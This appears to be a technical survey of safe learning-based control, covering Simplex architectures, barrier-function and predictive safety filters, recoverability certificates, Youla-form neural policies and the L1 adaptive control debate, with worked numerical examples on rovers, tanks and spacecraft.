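Several designs include the kind of safeguard Rohrs and colleagues called for in the control loop itself. The learner stays connected to the live system and may change its policy at every step, but a separate component checks each action before it reaches the plant. The learner can still oscillate or drift as adaptive controllers can. Whether this harms the plant depends mostly on the checking component and the accuracy of its plant model.

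### The Simplex architecture

Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues explain in *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties* that engineers originally proposed the Simplex architecture for reliable upgrades to a running control system. The old controller stayed installed so that it could take over if the new one behaved incorrectly. Barron Associates' slides on a US Air Force research programme, *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy*, credit the framework to Lui Sha, Bruce Krogh and Danbing Seto at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s and 2000s. The same arrangement suits a learner that revises its own policy, because the learner is in effect continually upgrading the controller.

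A Simplex system has an untrusted controller, a backup controller that engineers have verified, and a switching rule that decides which of them drives the plant. The rule depends on the backup's recoverable region. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, illustrate it with a ground rover whose backup does nothing but brake. At speed $v$ and maximum deceleration $a_{max}$, the rover needs a distance of

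$$d_{br} = \frac{v^2}{2a_{max}}$$

to stop. The recoverable region contains every state in which the nearest obstacle is farther away than that.

In general, let $f(s,u)$ be the state that follows when the plant receives action $u$ in state $s$, and let $\beta(s)$ be the backup's action. The recoverable region $\mathcal R$ is the largest set that contains no unsafe state and satisfies

$$s\in\mathcal R \;\Rightarrow\; f(s,\beta(s))\in\mathcal R.$$

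The backup takes over whenever $f(s,u)$ would fall outside $\mathcal R$.

Suppose a rover with $a_{max}=2$ m/s² is travelling at 4 m/s, with an obstacle 4.5 m ahead and a decision every 0.1 seconds. If the untrusted controller proposes coasting, the rover will be 4.1 m from the obstacle at the next decision and will need 4 m to stop, so the action passes. If it proposes accelerating at 2 m/s², the rover will be 4.09 m away and will need 4.41 m to stop. Neither action would cause a collision within the next 0.1 seconds, but after accelerating, the backup could no longer prevent one. The rule therefore rejects that action, and the rover brakes and stops half a metre short of the obstacle.

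The safety proof is a short induction. The plant starts in $\mathcal R$, and at each step either the untrusted action keeps it there or the backup does. The proof makes no assumption about how fast the policy changes or whether its learning rule is stable. However, it guarantees only that the plant avoids states the designer has declared unsafe, so a rover could shuttle back and forth inside its recoverable region until its motors wear out and still satisfy the theorem.

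The proof also depends on the plant model. If the floor is wet and the rover can brake at only 1 m/s², the backup in the example still takes over at the same point but hits the obstacle at about 2.6 m/s. Maderbacher and colleagues point out that many papers on Simplex assume a verified backup and a correct switching rule, although obtaining them is the hard part.

Verification software is usually conservative, so it makes the recoverable region too small and causes needless switches to the backup. Maderbacher and colleagues address this by letting the region grow during operation. In their example, two connected water tanks must never fill above 0.8 m, and if the level in the right-hand tank falls below 0.12 m, it must return to 0.3 m within 30 time units. They first verified the backup for a narrow range of starting levels. When the untrusted controller later proposed an action that would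 leave the verified region, the software calculated whether the backup could meet these requirements from the new state. If it could, the software added that state and all states reachable from it to the region. The region therefore grew toward the states that this particular controller's actions led to.

Such calculations can be too slow for a small onboard computer. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a compromise in which engineers characterise each backup controller beforehand, and the running system uses the results to assemble a safe region for its current conditions. In three test runs, a vehicle stayed within 1 m of its path, and a backup took over about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds.

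### Handing control back

Phan and colleagues report that in traditional Simplex, the backup keeps control permanently once it takes over. This is reasonable after a failed upgrade, because engineers can take their time inspecting the new controller. For a learner, however, a single bad proposal ends both the task and the learning.

The Neural Simplex architecture adds a way to return control to the neural network after the backup controller takes over. After a switch, the network runs in shadow mode, where it keeps proposing actions that do not reach the plant. A simulation predicts the effect of each action over one time step. Unrecoverable actions receive a large negative reward, other actions receive a reward based on performance, and a reinforcement learning algorithm uses the results to retrain the network. The network's parameters change only while the backup is in control, so the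 network never controls the plant in the middle of an update.

The system can return control to the retrained network once a simulation of that network runs for a set number of steps without triggering the switching rule. A simpler option is to wait until the plant is far enough from the switching boundary. Both are stricter than checking only that the next action is acceptable, which could make control switch back and forth at every step. The choice between them does not affect safety, provided that control never returns in a state where the rule would immediately revoke it.

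Retraining in this way carries the simulation's errors into the network. On the wet floor, the same wrong braking figure would affect both the switching rule and the training samples, so the network would learn to stay inside an unsafe region.

### Checking plans instead of verifying a backup

Verifying a backup in advance is often impractical, particularly if the backup is itself a neural network or an optimiser. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed that requirement by checking individual plans during operation. ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, meaning machines under computer control.)

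At every step, the untrusted controller proposes a command, and an unverified backup controller generates a plan that begins with that command. For the rover, a plan might be to accelerate once, brake until stationary and then remain stopped. A decision module simulates the plan or, if disturbances are possible, computes all the states that could result. It accepts the plan only if every state is admissible and the last command can safely repeat forever. An accepted plan replaces the stored one. If the plan fails the check or the calculation takes too long, the stored plan stays in place. The plant then receives the first command of whichever plan is now stored.

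The safety theorem requires an initial safe plan and a decision module that never accepts an unsafe one. Under these conditions, the plant stays safe even if both controllers are wrong at every step, because a safe plan is always stored. This guarantee is limited, since a module that rejected every new plan would also satisfy it and leave the rover parked. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which gives conditions for the untrusted controller to keep full control. Its commands must always be recoverable, the backup must find a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module must accept every safe plan. The last two conditions are hard to meet for a complicated plant.

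The method also needs an accurate model, fast computation and a safe state in which each plan can end. A car can pull over, a drone can land, and a group of fixed-wing aircraft can circle without crossing paths. For a plant that cannot stop, Mehmood and colleagues suggest ending the plan near a steady operating point where a simple controller is known to be stable.

### Barrier-function filters

A Simplex system replaces the whole action. A barrier-function filter changes it only as much as necessary. The designer chooses a function $h(x)$ that is positive in the safe region, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The filter then solves

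$$\min_u\; |u-u_{prop}|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $u_{prop}$ is the learner's proposal and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The constraint lets $h$ fall quickly while the plant is far from the boundary, but more and more slowly as it approaches. At the boundary itself, $h$ may not fall at all.

Consider the plant $\dot x = u$ with the limit $x\le 1$. Setting $h=1-x$ turns the constraint into

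$$u \le \alpha(1-x).$$

With $\alpha=2$ and $x=0.9$, the largest permitted action is 0.2. The filter reduces a proposed action of 1 to 0.2 and leaves a proposal of 0.1 or −3 unchanged. If every proposal exceeds the maximum for the current $x$, the plant follows $\dot x = 2(1-x)$. The gap then shrinks exponentially, so the plant approaches the limit without crossing it.

Now add a constant push of 0.3 that the model leaves out. With the same filter and the same learner,

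$$\dot x = 2(1-x) + 0.3 = 2(1.15 - x),$$

and the plant settles at 1.15, past the limit. The filter does pull back once $x$ exceeds 1, because the permitted action turns negative, but at 1.15 it only just balances the push. In general, the overshoot is the push divided by $\alpha$.

If the push is known never to exceed $D$, tightening the constraint to $u \le \alpha(1-x) - D$ fixes this. With $D=0.3$, the largest permitted action at $x=0.9$ is −0.1, and the plant settles at 1 when the push is at full strength. With no push, it settles at 0.85, so the margin reduces the working range. If the push is actually 0.5, the plant settles at 1.1. A learner can estimate the push from data, but the guarantee then depends on a bound on the estimation error.

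Raising $\alpha$ also reduces the overshoot, but it creates a timing problem because a computer applies the filter only at intervals. Suppose the filter runs every 0.1 seconds with $\alpha=20$. At $x=0.9$, it permits an action of 2. A learner that takes the largest permitted action moves the plant to 1.1 before the next check. The filter then requires an action of −2, which returns the plant to 0.9, and the cycle repeats, so the filter helps cause the oscillation. With $\alpha=2$, the gap to the limit shrinks by a fifth at each check and the plant never crosses the limit. Nigam and Talcott (2023), in *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures*, treat whether a safety monitor samples often enough as a verification problem in its own right.

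Choosing $h$ is harder for a plant with inertia. If a rover's $h$ is just its distance from an obstacle, $dh/dt$ is minus the speed, which the current acceleration command has not yet affected. A better choice subtracts the braking distance:

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a_{max}},$$

where $d$ is the distance to the obstacle. For the rover at 4 m/s and 4.5 m from the obstacle, $h$ is 0.5. With $\alpha=2$, the filter requires it to brake at 1.5 m/s² or more, although the Simplex rule would have let it coast for another step. A barrier filter generally intervenes earlier and more gently.

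### Predictive filters

A predictive filter tests whether a safe plan would remain after the proposed action. It uses a model to simulate the action, then searches for a sequence of later actions that keeps the plant within its limits and ends in a state known to be safe. If it finds one, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, it looks for the closest action that leaves a safe plan, or follows the plan it found at the previous step. Black-Box Simplex is similar, but a separate controller does the search.

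For the plant $\dot x=u$ at $x=0.9$, with a decision every 0.1 seconds, a predictive filter accepts a proposed input of 1 because a safe plan exists, which is to move to 1.0 and stop there. The barrier filter with $\alpha=2$ would have cut the same input to 0.2. The predictive filter is less restrictive in this case, but it leaves no margin for error. The unmodelled push of 0.3 would carry the plant to 1.03, past the limit, by the next decision. The fix is again to assume a bound on the push, and to require a plan that works for every push within that bound.

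Checking an action by predicting the states that could follow it takes a lot of computation, because the set of possible states usually grows with each step of the prediction. Fixing the backup controller in advance can save time, because the filter no longer has to search for one. In *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*, Llanes, Abate and Coogan compute at each moment the set of states that two drones could reach under a backup controller. However, a filter with a fixed backup rejects any action after which that backup could not keep the system safe, even if a different manoeuvre would have worked.

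### A theorem about learning under a filter

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a filter does not reduce the final policy's performance. Many researchers have assumed that it does, because a filter blocks actions that the learner might have benefited from or learned from.

The analysis uses a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which the reward and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Some states count as failures, and a policy is safe only if it has zero probability of ever entering one. Many other methods for safe reinforcement learning only limit the expected penalty for failures, which still allows an occasional catastrophe.

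Let $\Omega^*$ be the largest set of states in which some policy can keep the plant forever without failure. An action is safe if every state that could follow it lies in $\Omega^*$. A perfect filter $\phi$ replaces each proposal $a$ in state $s$ by $\phi(s,a)$ so that

- $\phi(s,a)$ is always a safe action, and
- $\phi(s,a)=a$ whenever $a$ is already safe.

The learner treats the filter as part of the plant. Oh and colleagues prove that the plant never leaves $\Omega^*$ during training, whatever the learner does. They also prove that any algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type with bounded rewards converges on the filtered problem. If a policy's expected reward in the filtered problem is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, then running that policy through the same filter gives an expected reward within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy's.

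The last result holds because the filter outputs only safe actions, so a policy combined with it cannot outperform the best safe policy. The filter also passes every safe action, so the learner can still find the best safe policy. An unsafe policy might score higher than the best safe policy, but that difference is not a loss under the theorem.

### Testing the assumptions

Oh and colleagues prove their result only for a perfect filter, though they summarise it as applying to any "sufficiently permissive" one. The same reasoning extends to a filter that always keeps the plant safe and passes every action the best safe policy would take. A filter that blocks some of those actions can limit performance however long the learner trains. Suppose the plant $\dot x=u$ starts at 0 with a top speed of 1, and the learner's penalty is the plant's distance from the limit, added up over time. A perfect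 filter lets the plant run at full speed to the limit, for a total penalty of 0.5. The barrier filter with $\alpha=2$ starts to slow it at $x=0.5$, which raises the lowest possible penalty to 0.625.

The theorem assumes that a safe set exists. Under the common assumption of Gaussian noise, very large disturbances have a tiny but nonzero probability, so for many plants no state is safe with probability one. The designer therefore has to assume a hard bound on disturbances, and the guarantee holds only while disturbances stay within that bound.

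Training must also start inside the safe set. A simulator can easily reset the plant to a state in this set, but a live system may restart outside it after a fault.

The assumption that neither the plant nor the filter changes is more serious for live systems, because drift is one of the main reasons for learning during operation. If a rover's brakes wear, $\Omega^*$ shrinks, and a filter that was perfect may become unsafe. If engineers update the filter to follow the drift, the learning problem changes and the convergence result no longer applies. Letting the recoverable region grow, as Maderbacher and colleagues do, has the same effect until the growth stops.

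The filter's output must also depend only on the current state and the proposed action, and not every design above meets this condition. A Simplex system may pass an action when the learner is in control but block the same action in the same state when the backup is in control. The output of Black-Box Simplex depends on the stored plan. Including the active controller or the stored plan in the state would formally solve the problem, but the learner would then need to observe that added information.

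The convergence result is only as strong as the learning algorithm's own guarantee, which is often weak for actor-critic methods with large neural networks. The result also does not cover how long convergence takes or how well the plant performs in the meantime. Oh and colleagues leave the speed of learning to future work.

The filter has to stay in place after training, because the learner has no incentive to stop proposing unsafe actions. In the filtered problem, an unsafe proposal earns the same reward as the safe action that replaces it. Phan and colleagues saw this with a simulated pendulum, where policies trained on the backup's substitute actions still made unrecoverable proposals in every test run. Penalising such proposals eliminated them, but a penalty changes the reward, so the theorem no longer covers the problem. A high intervention rate is consistent with the theorem, but it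 means that the plant relies heavily on the filter.

### When the filter is learned

The assumption that a perfect filter exists is the hardest to meet. Oh and colleagues note that the standard numerical method for computing one does not scale beyond six continuous state dimensions. Their test problems with a simulated car had more than 40 observation dimensions, so they trained neural networks to estimate how safe each state was and to act as the backup controller.

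Two filters used these networks. The first relied directly on the safety estimate, and the car still committed some violations during training. The second simulated the proposed action followed by the learned backup, and allowed the action only if the car could reach a known safe state, such as standing still. The car committed no violations with this filter in five training runs on each of two tasks. The second filter is much closer to the theorem because an error in the backup network only makes it more cautious. However, the car was itself simulated, so the result does not show how the filter would perform if its simulation differed from the plant.

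Errors in a learned filter are dangerous partly because the learner tends to find them. Suppose a filter is wrong in one state in a thousand, and the reward is highest there. A random policy would rarely reach that state, but a reinforcement learner would seek it out once it had found the reward. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar effect in systems that plan with learned models, where optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. The paper adds that model errors can accumulate over a predicted trajectory, which would affect a predictive filter with a long horizon. Policy lag makes the problem worse, because a filter trained on data from last month's policy may be least accurate in the states that this month's policy visits.

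One remedy is to measure the errors and subtract an allowance for them. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) accepts an action only if

$$\hat h(x,u) \ge \hat Q,$$

where $\hat h$ is the predicted safety value and $\hat Q$ is a quantile of the prediction errors, recalibrated at every step. If predictions have usually been too high by up to 0.1, actions need a predicted value of at least 0.1. This works like the margin $D$ in the barrier example, except that data determine its size. But a quantile by definition leaves some share of errors above it. The method therefore offers a weaker assurance than the zero probability of failure in the theorem, and it can correct for a new kind of error only after that error has begun to appear.

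### Faults that the learner has to explore

A filter that works perfectly can still prevent a learner from learning. For example, suppose a spacecraft's pointing error $e$ obeys $\dot e=u$, with the policy $u=-e$. If a fault reverses the thrusters, so that $\dot e=-u$, the policy makes the error grow as fast as it used to shrink. But if the error is zero when the fault occurs, the policy sends no command, so the fault has no visible effect. The learner can discover the reversal only by moving the spacecraft and observing the result, which is another form of the need for persistent excitation.

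Suppose the error is 0.1 at the time of the fault and the learner needs one second of data to identify the problem. By then the error has grown to 0.27, and the learner reverses its commands and recovers. A safety monitor with a limit of 0.2 would intervene after 0.69 seconds. If its backup takes over permanently, it stops a learner that would have started to recover 0.31 seconds later. The outcome is even worse if the backup uses the same thrusters and the same rule $u=-e$, because the error then keeps growing.

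*Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026) found this conflict in a simulated spacecraft. The learned controller could recover from 97.8% of reversed-actuator faults, while a conventional controller without information about the fault recovered from none. Yet a latching safety shield, which stays engaged once triggered, could suppress the learned controller.

Shojaei's solution is to give the controller a limited time to adapt. The shield takes over only if the plant has not recovered by this deadline, which is set using a statistical method, split-conformal prediction. In the standard form of this method, engineers record how long recovery takes in a set of calibration runs and sort the times. With 99 runs and a tolerated error of 5%, the deadline is the 95th shortest time. A new recovery then has at most a 5% chance of taking longer, if it comes from the same population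 as the calibration runs. Shojaei reports that the controller remained 94.5% autonomous with such a deadline, and that the shield still caught cases in which the controller failed to recover.

The condition about the population is restrictive. When Shojaei tested faults outside the training range, the success rate was only 57–67%, even after retraining. A deadline calibrated on familiar faults might be too short for an unfamiliar one, or might give a controller time it could not use.

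The learner's deadline must also account for how long the plant can wait, which cannot be determined from recovery times alone. In the reversed-thruster example, suppose that a second, healthy set can rescue the spacecraft as long as the error is below 1. If the error starts at 0.1, it reaches 1 after 2.3 seconds, so any deadline between 1 and 2.3 seconds works. If it starts at 0.4, it reaches 1 after 0.92 seconds, before the learner has identified the fault, so no deadline can protect both the spacecraft and the learner's chance to recover. A designer would need a model of the plant to calculate how long it can wait.

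Some designs derive a time limit for recovery by proof. Nigam and Talcott had already formulated time-bounded recoverability as a problem for automatic verification, where the aim is to prove that the system returns from a riskier condition to a less risky one within a set time. *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026) calculates a bound for a controller that adapts while the plant is already outside its safe set. In a simulation starting at $h=-1.35$, an adaptive controller with a margin for parameter error returned to the safe set in 0.53 seconds, within the calculated bound of 2.32 seconds, and stayed there. A controller without the margin entered the safe set at 0.71 seconds but left again and ended the five-second run at $h=-5.32$. A monitor could use the calculated bound as a deadline, though that deadline would be about four times as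 long as this recovery took. The bound also assumes that the designer knows the form of the plant's equations and lacks only some parameter values.

### Certifying the recovery instead of the controller

Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, question the usual aim of keeping the running controller inside a safe set. A filter with that aim needs a good model near the edge of the set, where a racing car's tyres slide or a robot makes contact, but models are usually worst there. The filter also interferes most in those conditions, although the robot may perform best in them. The researchers propose certifying only a trusted recovery mode and letting the deployed controller run unmodified until it is time to switch to it.

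The recovery mode follows a reference trajectory. Around this lies a tube of radius $r$, within which engineers have shown that recovery brings the plant closer to the reference at a rate of at least $\gamma$. If $L$ is the distance from the reference, measured in a suitable way, and the system switches to recovery at time $\tau$, then a time $T$ later

$$L(\tau+T) \le \frac{\bar d}{\gamma} + \left(L(\tau)-\frac{\bar d}{\gamma}\right)e^{-\gamma T}.$$

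Here $\bar d$ is the largest combined effect of disturbances and model error. The theorem holds if the plant is inside the tube at the moment of switching and $\bar d\le\gamma r$. The product $\gamma r$ is the tube's safety margin because the recovery mode pulls a plant at the tube's edge inwards at that speed.

The plant $\dot x=u$ shows how this differs from the barrier filter. Suppose the recovery mode is $u=-2(x-0.5)$, which steers towards 0.5, and the tube covers 0 to 1. Then $\gamma=2$, $r=0.5$ and the margin is 1. The push of 0.3 is well within the margin, and after a switch the plant settles at 0.65. The same push took the filtered plant to 1.15 because the learner was still driving it towards the limit.

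The system must also decide when to switch. Berrueta and colleagues define a recovery energy $V=\tfrac12L^2$, whose value at the edge of the tube is $E_{max}$. If the second derivative of $V$ under the deployed controller never exceeds $C$ in size, that controller can safely continue for

$$\frac{1}{C}\left[-\dot V+\sqrt{\dot V^2+2C\,(E_{max}-V)}\right].$$

At $x=0.9$ with a constant action of 1, $V=0.08$, $\dot V=0.4$, $E_{max}=0.125$ and $C=1$. The formula gives 0.1 seconds, exactly the time the plant takes to reach the edge at 1. The barrier filter would have cut the action to 0.2 immediately. The recoverability approach avoids a needless intervention if the learner was about to turn back, but otherwise it takes control away from the learner completely, whereas the barrier filter would only have slowed the learner down.

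The approach reduces the amount of modelling but does not eliminate it. Berrueta and colleagues claim that the deployed controller has no modelling requirement, which is true after the switch, but the formula above uses a prediction of how that controller will behave on the plant. With the push of 0.3, the plant reaches the edge in 0.077 seconds, so a switch scheduled for 0.1 seconds would come too late. The system could check its position more often or switch earlier, but this would require an estimate of how wrong the prediction might be.

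The theory also covers only one switch, from the deployed controller to the recovery mode. If the learner has to keep operating, a designer would need to add a rule for returning control to it, as in Neural Simplex, and show that repeated switching is safe. Without such a rule, the certificate gives the learner more freedom before the recovery mode takes over but does not let it resume control after it has improved.

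A fault can invalidate the certificate as well. If the actuator in the example reverses, the recovery mode pushes away from 0.5 instead of towards it. This is equivalent to a model error of $4(x-0.5)$, which reaches 2 at the edge of the tube, twice the margin. A recovery mode for such a fault would need separate actuators or some way to detect the reversal. If it relied on detection, it would also have to adapt, and would need informative data when experiments on the plant are most dangerous.

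## Analysis of designs that let only part of the controller learn

A safety filter has to check every action while the plant runs. A designer can avoid this by restricting what the learner can change, so that every policy it can learn is stable on the modelled plant. The designer can then prove stability before any learning takes place, but how well the proof applies to the real plant depends on the model's accuracy.

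### Learning from the model's errors

The plant $P=1/(s+1)^3$ consists of three identical lags in series. With the controller $u=-Ky$, the poles of the loop satisfy $(s+1)^3+K=0$, and the loop is unstable for any $K$ above 8. If a learner adjusts $K$, nothing in this design prevents it from trying $K=10$, at which the output oscillates and the swings double in size about every nine time units.

The Youla parameterisation, which Dante Youla and Vladimír Kučera arrived at separately in the 1970s, gives the learner something else to adjust. A model runs alongside the plant and receives the same input. The learner sees only the prediction error $\tilde y$, the measured output minus the model's output, and acts through $u=-Q\tilde y$. Suppose a disturbance $d$ adds to the plant's output. If the model is exact, then

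$$\tilde y = (Pu+d)-Pu = d, \qquad y=(1-PQ)\,d.$$

The action cancels out of the prediction error, so there is no feedback loop through the learner. Every constant $Q$ gives a stable system, and so does every $Q$ that is itself a stable dynamical system.

A stable system can still perform badly. With $Q=10$, a steady disturbance of 1 becomes an output of −9, while $Q=1$ removes the disturbance completely. If a learner tried $Q=10$ before reaching $Q=1$, the output would stay bounded, but an output of −9 might still cause damage.

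For linear plants, requiring $Q$ to be stable excludes no stabilising controller. The fixed gain $K$ is the same controller as $Q=K/(1+KP)$, which is stable for positive gains below 8 and unstable above. The learner can therefore reach $K=4$ in this form but not $K=10$.

An error in the model brings the loop back. If the real plant is twice as strong as the model, then $\tilde y = 2Pu+d-Pu = Pu+d$, and the learner is once more controlling $P$ through feedback. With $Q=10$ the poles are the same as for $K=10$, so the system is unstable. If the real plant is $(1+\delta)P$, stability requires

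$$-1 < \delta Q < 8.$$

At $Q=10$, the plant can be up to 80% stronger than the model but only 10% weaker. A weak plant is worse because the model overestimates the effect of each action. The learner treats the missing effect as a disturbance and increases its action in the same direction. At half the modelled strength, the output doubles about once per time unit.

### Neural networks in the Youla form

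A plant that is unstable by itself also needs a base controller to stabilise it. The learner's output is then an addition to the base controller's, and the predictions come from an observer, a model that keeps correcting its estimate of the plant's state from the measurements. For a linear plant $x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t$ with measurements $y_t=Cx_t+v_t$, the observer's error obeys

$$\tilde x_{t+1}=(A-LC)\,\tilde x_t + w_t - L v_t,$$

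where $L$ is the correction gain. The action $u_t$ is absent, as before.

In *React to Surprises*, Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended this structure to nonlinear plants and neural networks. They wanted more than stability around one operating point, because a learned policy will meet conditions absent from its training data. They require contraction, which means that two runs with the same inputs but different starting states converge exponentially. They also require a Lipschitz bound, which means that a small change in the inputs causes at most a proportionally small change in the response. They assume that the loop has both properties under the base controller alone, and that the observer matches the plant exactly when there are no disturbances.

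| Plant | Measurements | Loop with any contracting, Lipschitz $Q$ | Does this form include every contracting, Lipschitz loop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | some outputs, noisy | contracting and Lipschitz | yes |
| nonlinear | full state, exact | contracting and Lipschitz | yes |
| nonlinear | some outputs, noisy | stays in a tube around the undisturbed path, wider for larger disturbances | yes, for certain forms of observer and base controller |

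A small counterexample shows why the result in the last row is weaker. The plant is $x_{t+1}=0.5|x_t|+u_t+w_t$, the observer is a copy without the disturbance $w_t$, and the learner applies $u=\min(2.5-5\tilde y,\,0)$. With a constant disturbance of 2 and no learner, the state settles at 4. With the learner, a run that starts at −1 reaches −8.4 and then 6.2 within four steps, and runs from different starting points never converge. This happens because the absolute value prevents $u$ from canceling out of the prediction error. The error still stays bounded, because its size at the next step is at most half its present size plus 2. In the long run it therefore cannot exceed 4, which also bounds the action and the state.

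Barbara and colleagues used a recurrent equilibrium network (REN) for $Q$, a neural network with memory in which one layer's output is the solution of an equation. The combination is called Youla-REN. A known construction turns any list of real numbers into the weights of a contracting, Lipschitz REN, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust those numbers freely while the network keeps both properties. RENs can approximate any contracting, Lipschitz system, so the drawbacks are mainly computational. Solving the equation at every control step can be slow for a large network, and the construction is hard to combine with sparse structures such as convolutions.

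In one simulation, the training cost covered only control effort, so the lowest-cost policy was to do nothing, which would have let the plant become unstable. Youla-REN reduced the cost and still kept the loop stable. Another simulation compared Youla-REN with residual learning, where a network also adds to the base controller's output but receives the raw measurements. Some residual policies looked stable over the 100-second training runs but diverged in longer tests. The Youla-REN policies did not diverge, which the theorem already implied because the model was exact. They also came close to the best possible cost, which is the more informative result.

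The third test, a linearised cart with a balancing pole, included model error. The pole's mass ranged from 0.14 to 0.35 kg, while the base controller assumed 0.2 kg. Barbara and colleagues therefore limited the gain of $Q$ using the small-gain theorem, which guarantees stability if the gains around a loop multiply to less than 1. For the three-lag plant, this means $|\delta Q|<1$, or an error of less than 10% in either direction at $Q=10$. This limit is exact for a weak plant and very cautious for a strong one. For the cart, they allowed $Q$ more gain at frequencies where its output had less effect on the prediction error. The resulting policies were stable and nearly optimal over the whole range of masses. An unconstrained network on top of the same base controller became unstable at low masses in long runs.

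### Magnitude and direction policies

Where the plant is already stable, or a base controller has made it so, a learner can manage with a poorer model. Furieri, Shenoy and colleagues (2025), in *MAD*, split each action into a magnitude and a direction:

$$u_t = \bigl|\mathcal M_t(w)+a_t(x_0)\bigr|\;D_t(x).$$

The direction $D_t$ can come from any neural network that takes the state as input and whose output has length at most 1. The magnitude comes from a stable operator $\mathcal M$ acting on the disturbances $w$ and a schedule $a_t$ that depends only on the starting state $x_0$. The controller reconstructs $w$ by comparing each measured state with the model's prediction. Since the direction cannot enlarge the action, the magnitude alone determines whether the action stays within the stable class. In the example, stability means that disturbances with finite total energy produce actions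 and states with finite total energy.

If the model is wrong, the guarantee holds as long as

$$\gamma(\mathcal M) < \frac{1}{\gamma(\Delta)\,\bigl(\gamma(\mathcal F)+1\bigr)},$$

where $\gamma$ denotes a gain, $\Delta$ the model error and $\mathcal F$ the plant's response to actions and disturbances. For a plant gain of 4 and a model-error gain of 0.1, $\mathcal M$ must have a gain below 2. With no model at all, the disturbance term has to go, which leaves $|a_t(x_0)|\,D_t(x)$. This policy is stable on any stable plant, and it still responds to the state. But a schedule with finite energy must fade to zero, so a disturbance that arrives late in the run meets little more than the base controller.

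The direction term is meant to make the policies more expressive. Even $u=Kx$ is hard to represent with a policy that acts only on reconstructed disturbances, because the policy has to compute the state from the entire history of disturbances. Furieri and colleagues add that no known network design can approximate every stable operator of the required kind. They tested their policies on two simulated vehicles crossing paths in a narrow corridor, and swapped the vehicles' starting areas after training. The policies with a direction term, including the version without a model, performed about as well as an ordinary neural network and much better than a policy that used only disturbances.

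The stability guarantee did not cover collisions, which were only penalized in the training loss. Two vehicles that collide and then reach their targets still satisfy the theorem. A designer who needs a hard limit would have to add a safety filter.

### L1 adaptive control

Classical adaptive control has its own version of the cancellation. Hovakimyan, Cao and colleagues (2011), in *L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain it with a plant that, for an input gain of 1, is

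$$\dot x=-ax+u+\theta x,$$

where $\theta$ is unknown but no larger in size than $\theta_{max}$. A predictor runs alongside it, and the learner updates its estimate $\hat\theta$ from the prediction error $\tilde x=\hat x-x$:

$$\dot{\hat x}=-a\hat x+u+\hat\theta x, \qquad \dot{\hat\theta}=-\Gamma\,x\,\tilde x.$$

Subtracting the plant from the predictor gives $\dot{\tilde x}=-a\tilde x+(\hat\theta-\theta)x$, which again does not contain $u$. By a Lyapunov argument, $|\tilde x|$ never exceeds $2\theta_{max}/\sqrt\Gamma$, which is 0.01 for $\theta_{max}=5$ and $\Gamma=10^6$. A small prediction error does not guarantee that the plant is stable, because $x$ and $\hat x$ could both grow without bound while staying close to each other.

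A conventional adaptive controller with a target of zero applies $u=-\hat\theta x$ directly, so a high learning gain sends fast oscillations to the actuator. L1 adaptive control puts a low-pass filter, such as $\omega/(s+\omega)$, in front of the actuator. Hovakimyan and colleagues argue that the learning speed can then be as high as the hardware allows, while the filter determines how robust the loop is. They recommend learning faster than the feedback loop responds, the reverse of the time-scale separation that protects the MIT rule.

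Their critics say that little learning is left in such a controller, and in this example the algebra supports them. The filter makes $\dot u=-\omega(u+\hat\theta x)$, and the predictor's equation says that $u+\hat\theta x=\dot{\hat x}+a\hat x$. Putting the two together and integrating from a zero start gives

$$u=-\omega\left(\hat x+a\int\hat x\,dt\right).$$

This is a proportional-integral (PI) controller, the standard fixed controller in industry, acting on $\hat x$, and its formula no longer contains the estimate $\hat\theta$. Since $\hat x$ differs from $x$ only by the prediction error, the result is a fixed PI controller with an added disturbance that dies away. Ortega and Panteley reach this conclusion for plants whose full state is measured in *L1–"Adaptive" Control Always Converges to a Linear PI Control*. They add that L1 control cannot stabilise a plant that the corresponding PI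 controller cannot.

Ioannou, Annaswamy and colleagues (2014), in *L1-Adaptive Control*, argue that the filter worsens the bounds on both performance and robustness compared with the same adaptive controller without it. They also object that high learning gains cause numerical problems and make the learner less robust to unmodelled dynamics. With $a=1$ and $x$ held at 1, the simplest way of computing the update becomes unstable unless the time step is shorter than about $1/\Gamma$, so a gain of $10^6$ needs about a million updates per time unit. Better numerical methods relax this limit. The equations suggest why robustness falls. If the actuator has a lag that the predictor leaves out, $u$ no longer cancels from the prediction error, and a very fast learner is back inside the feedback loop.

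*What is L1 adaptive control* argues that comparisons favouring the method are misleading because they do not show which component made the difference. It notes that filters were already used in adaptive control. These criticisms are not fully independent, since Ortega also co-wrote the 2014 paper.

Hovakimyan's group has posted rebuttals calling the criticism's claims wrong. In its *Q&A regarding L1 adaptive control*, however, the group accepts that L1 control is closely related to PI control for linear plants with known parameters and an unknown disturbance. It describes the L1 controller as a PI controller modified both to integrate the prediction error instead of the tracking error and to filter the output. The integrator's gain can then be as high as the processor permits, which the group says lets the controller compensate for rapidly changing uncertainties. The group lists the choice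 of filter as an open problem.

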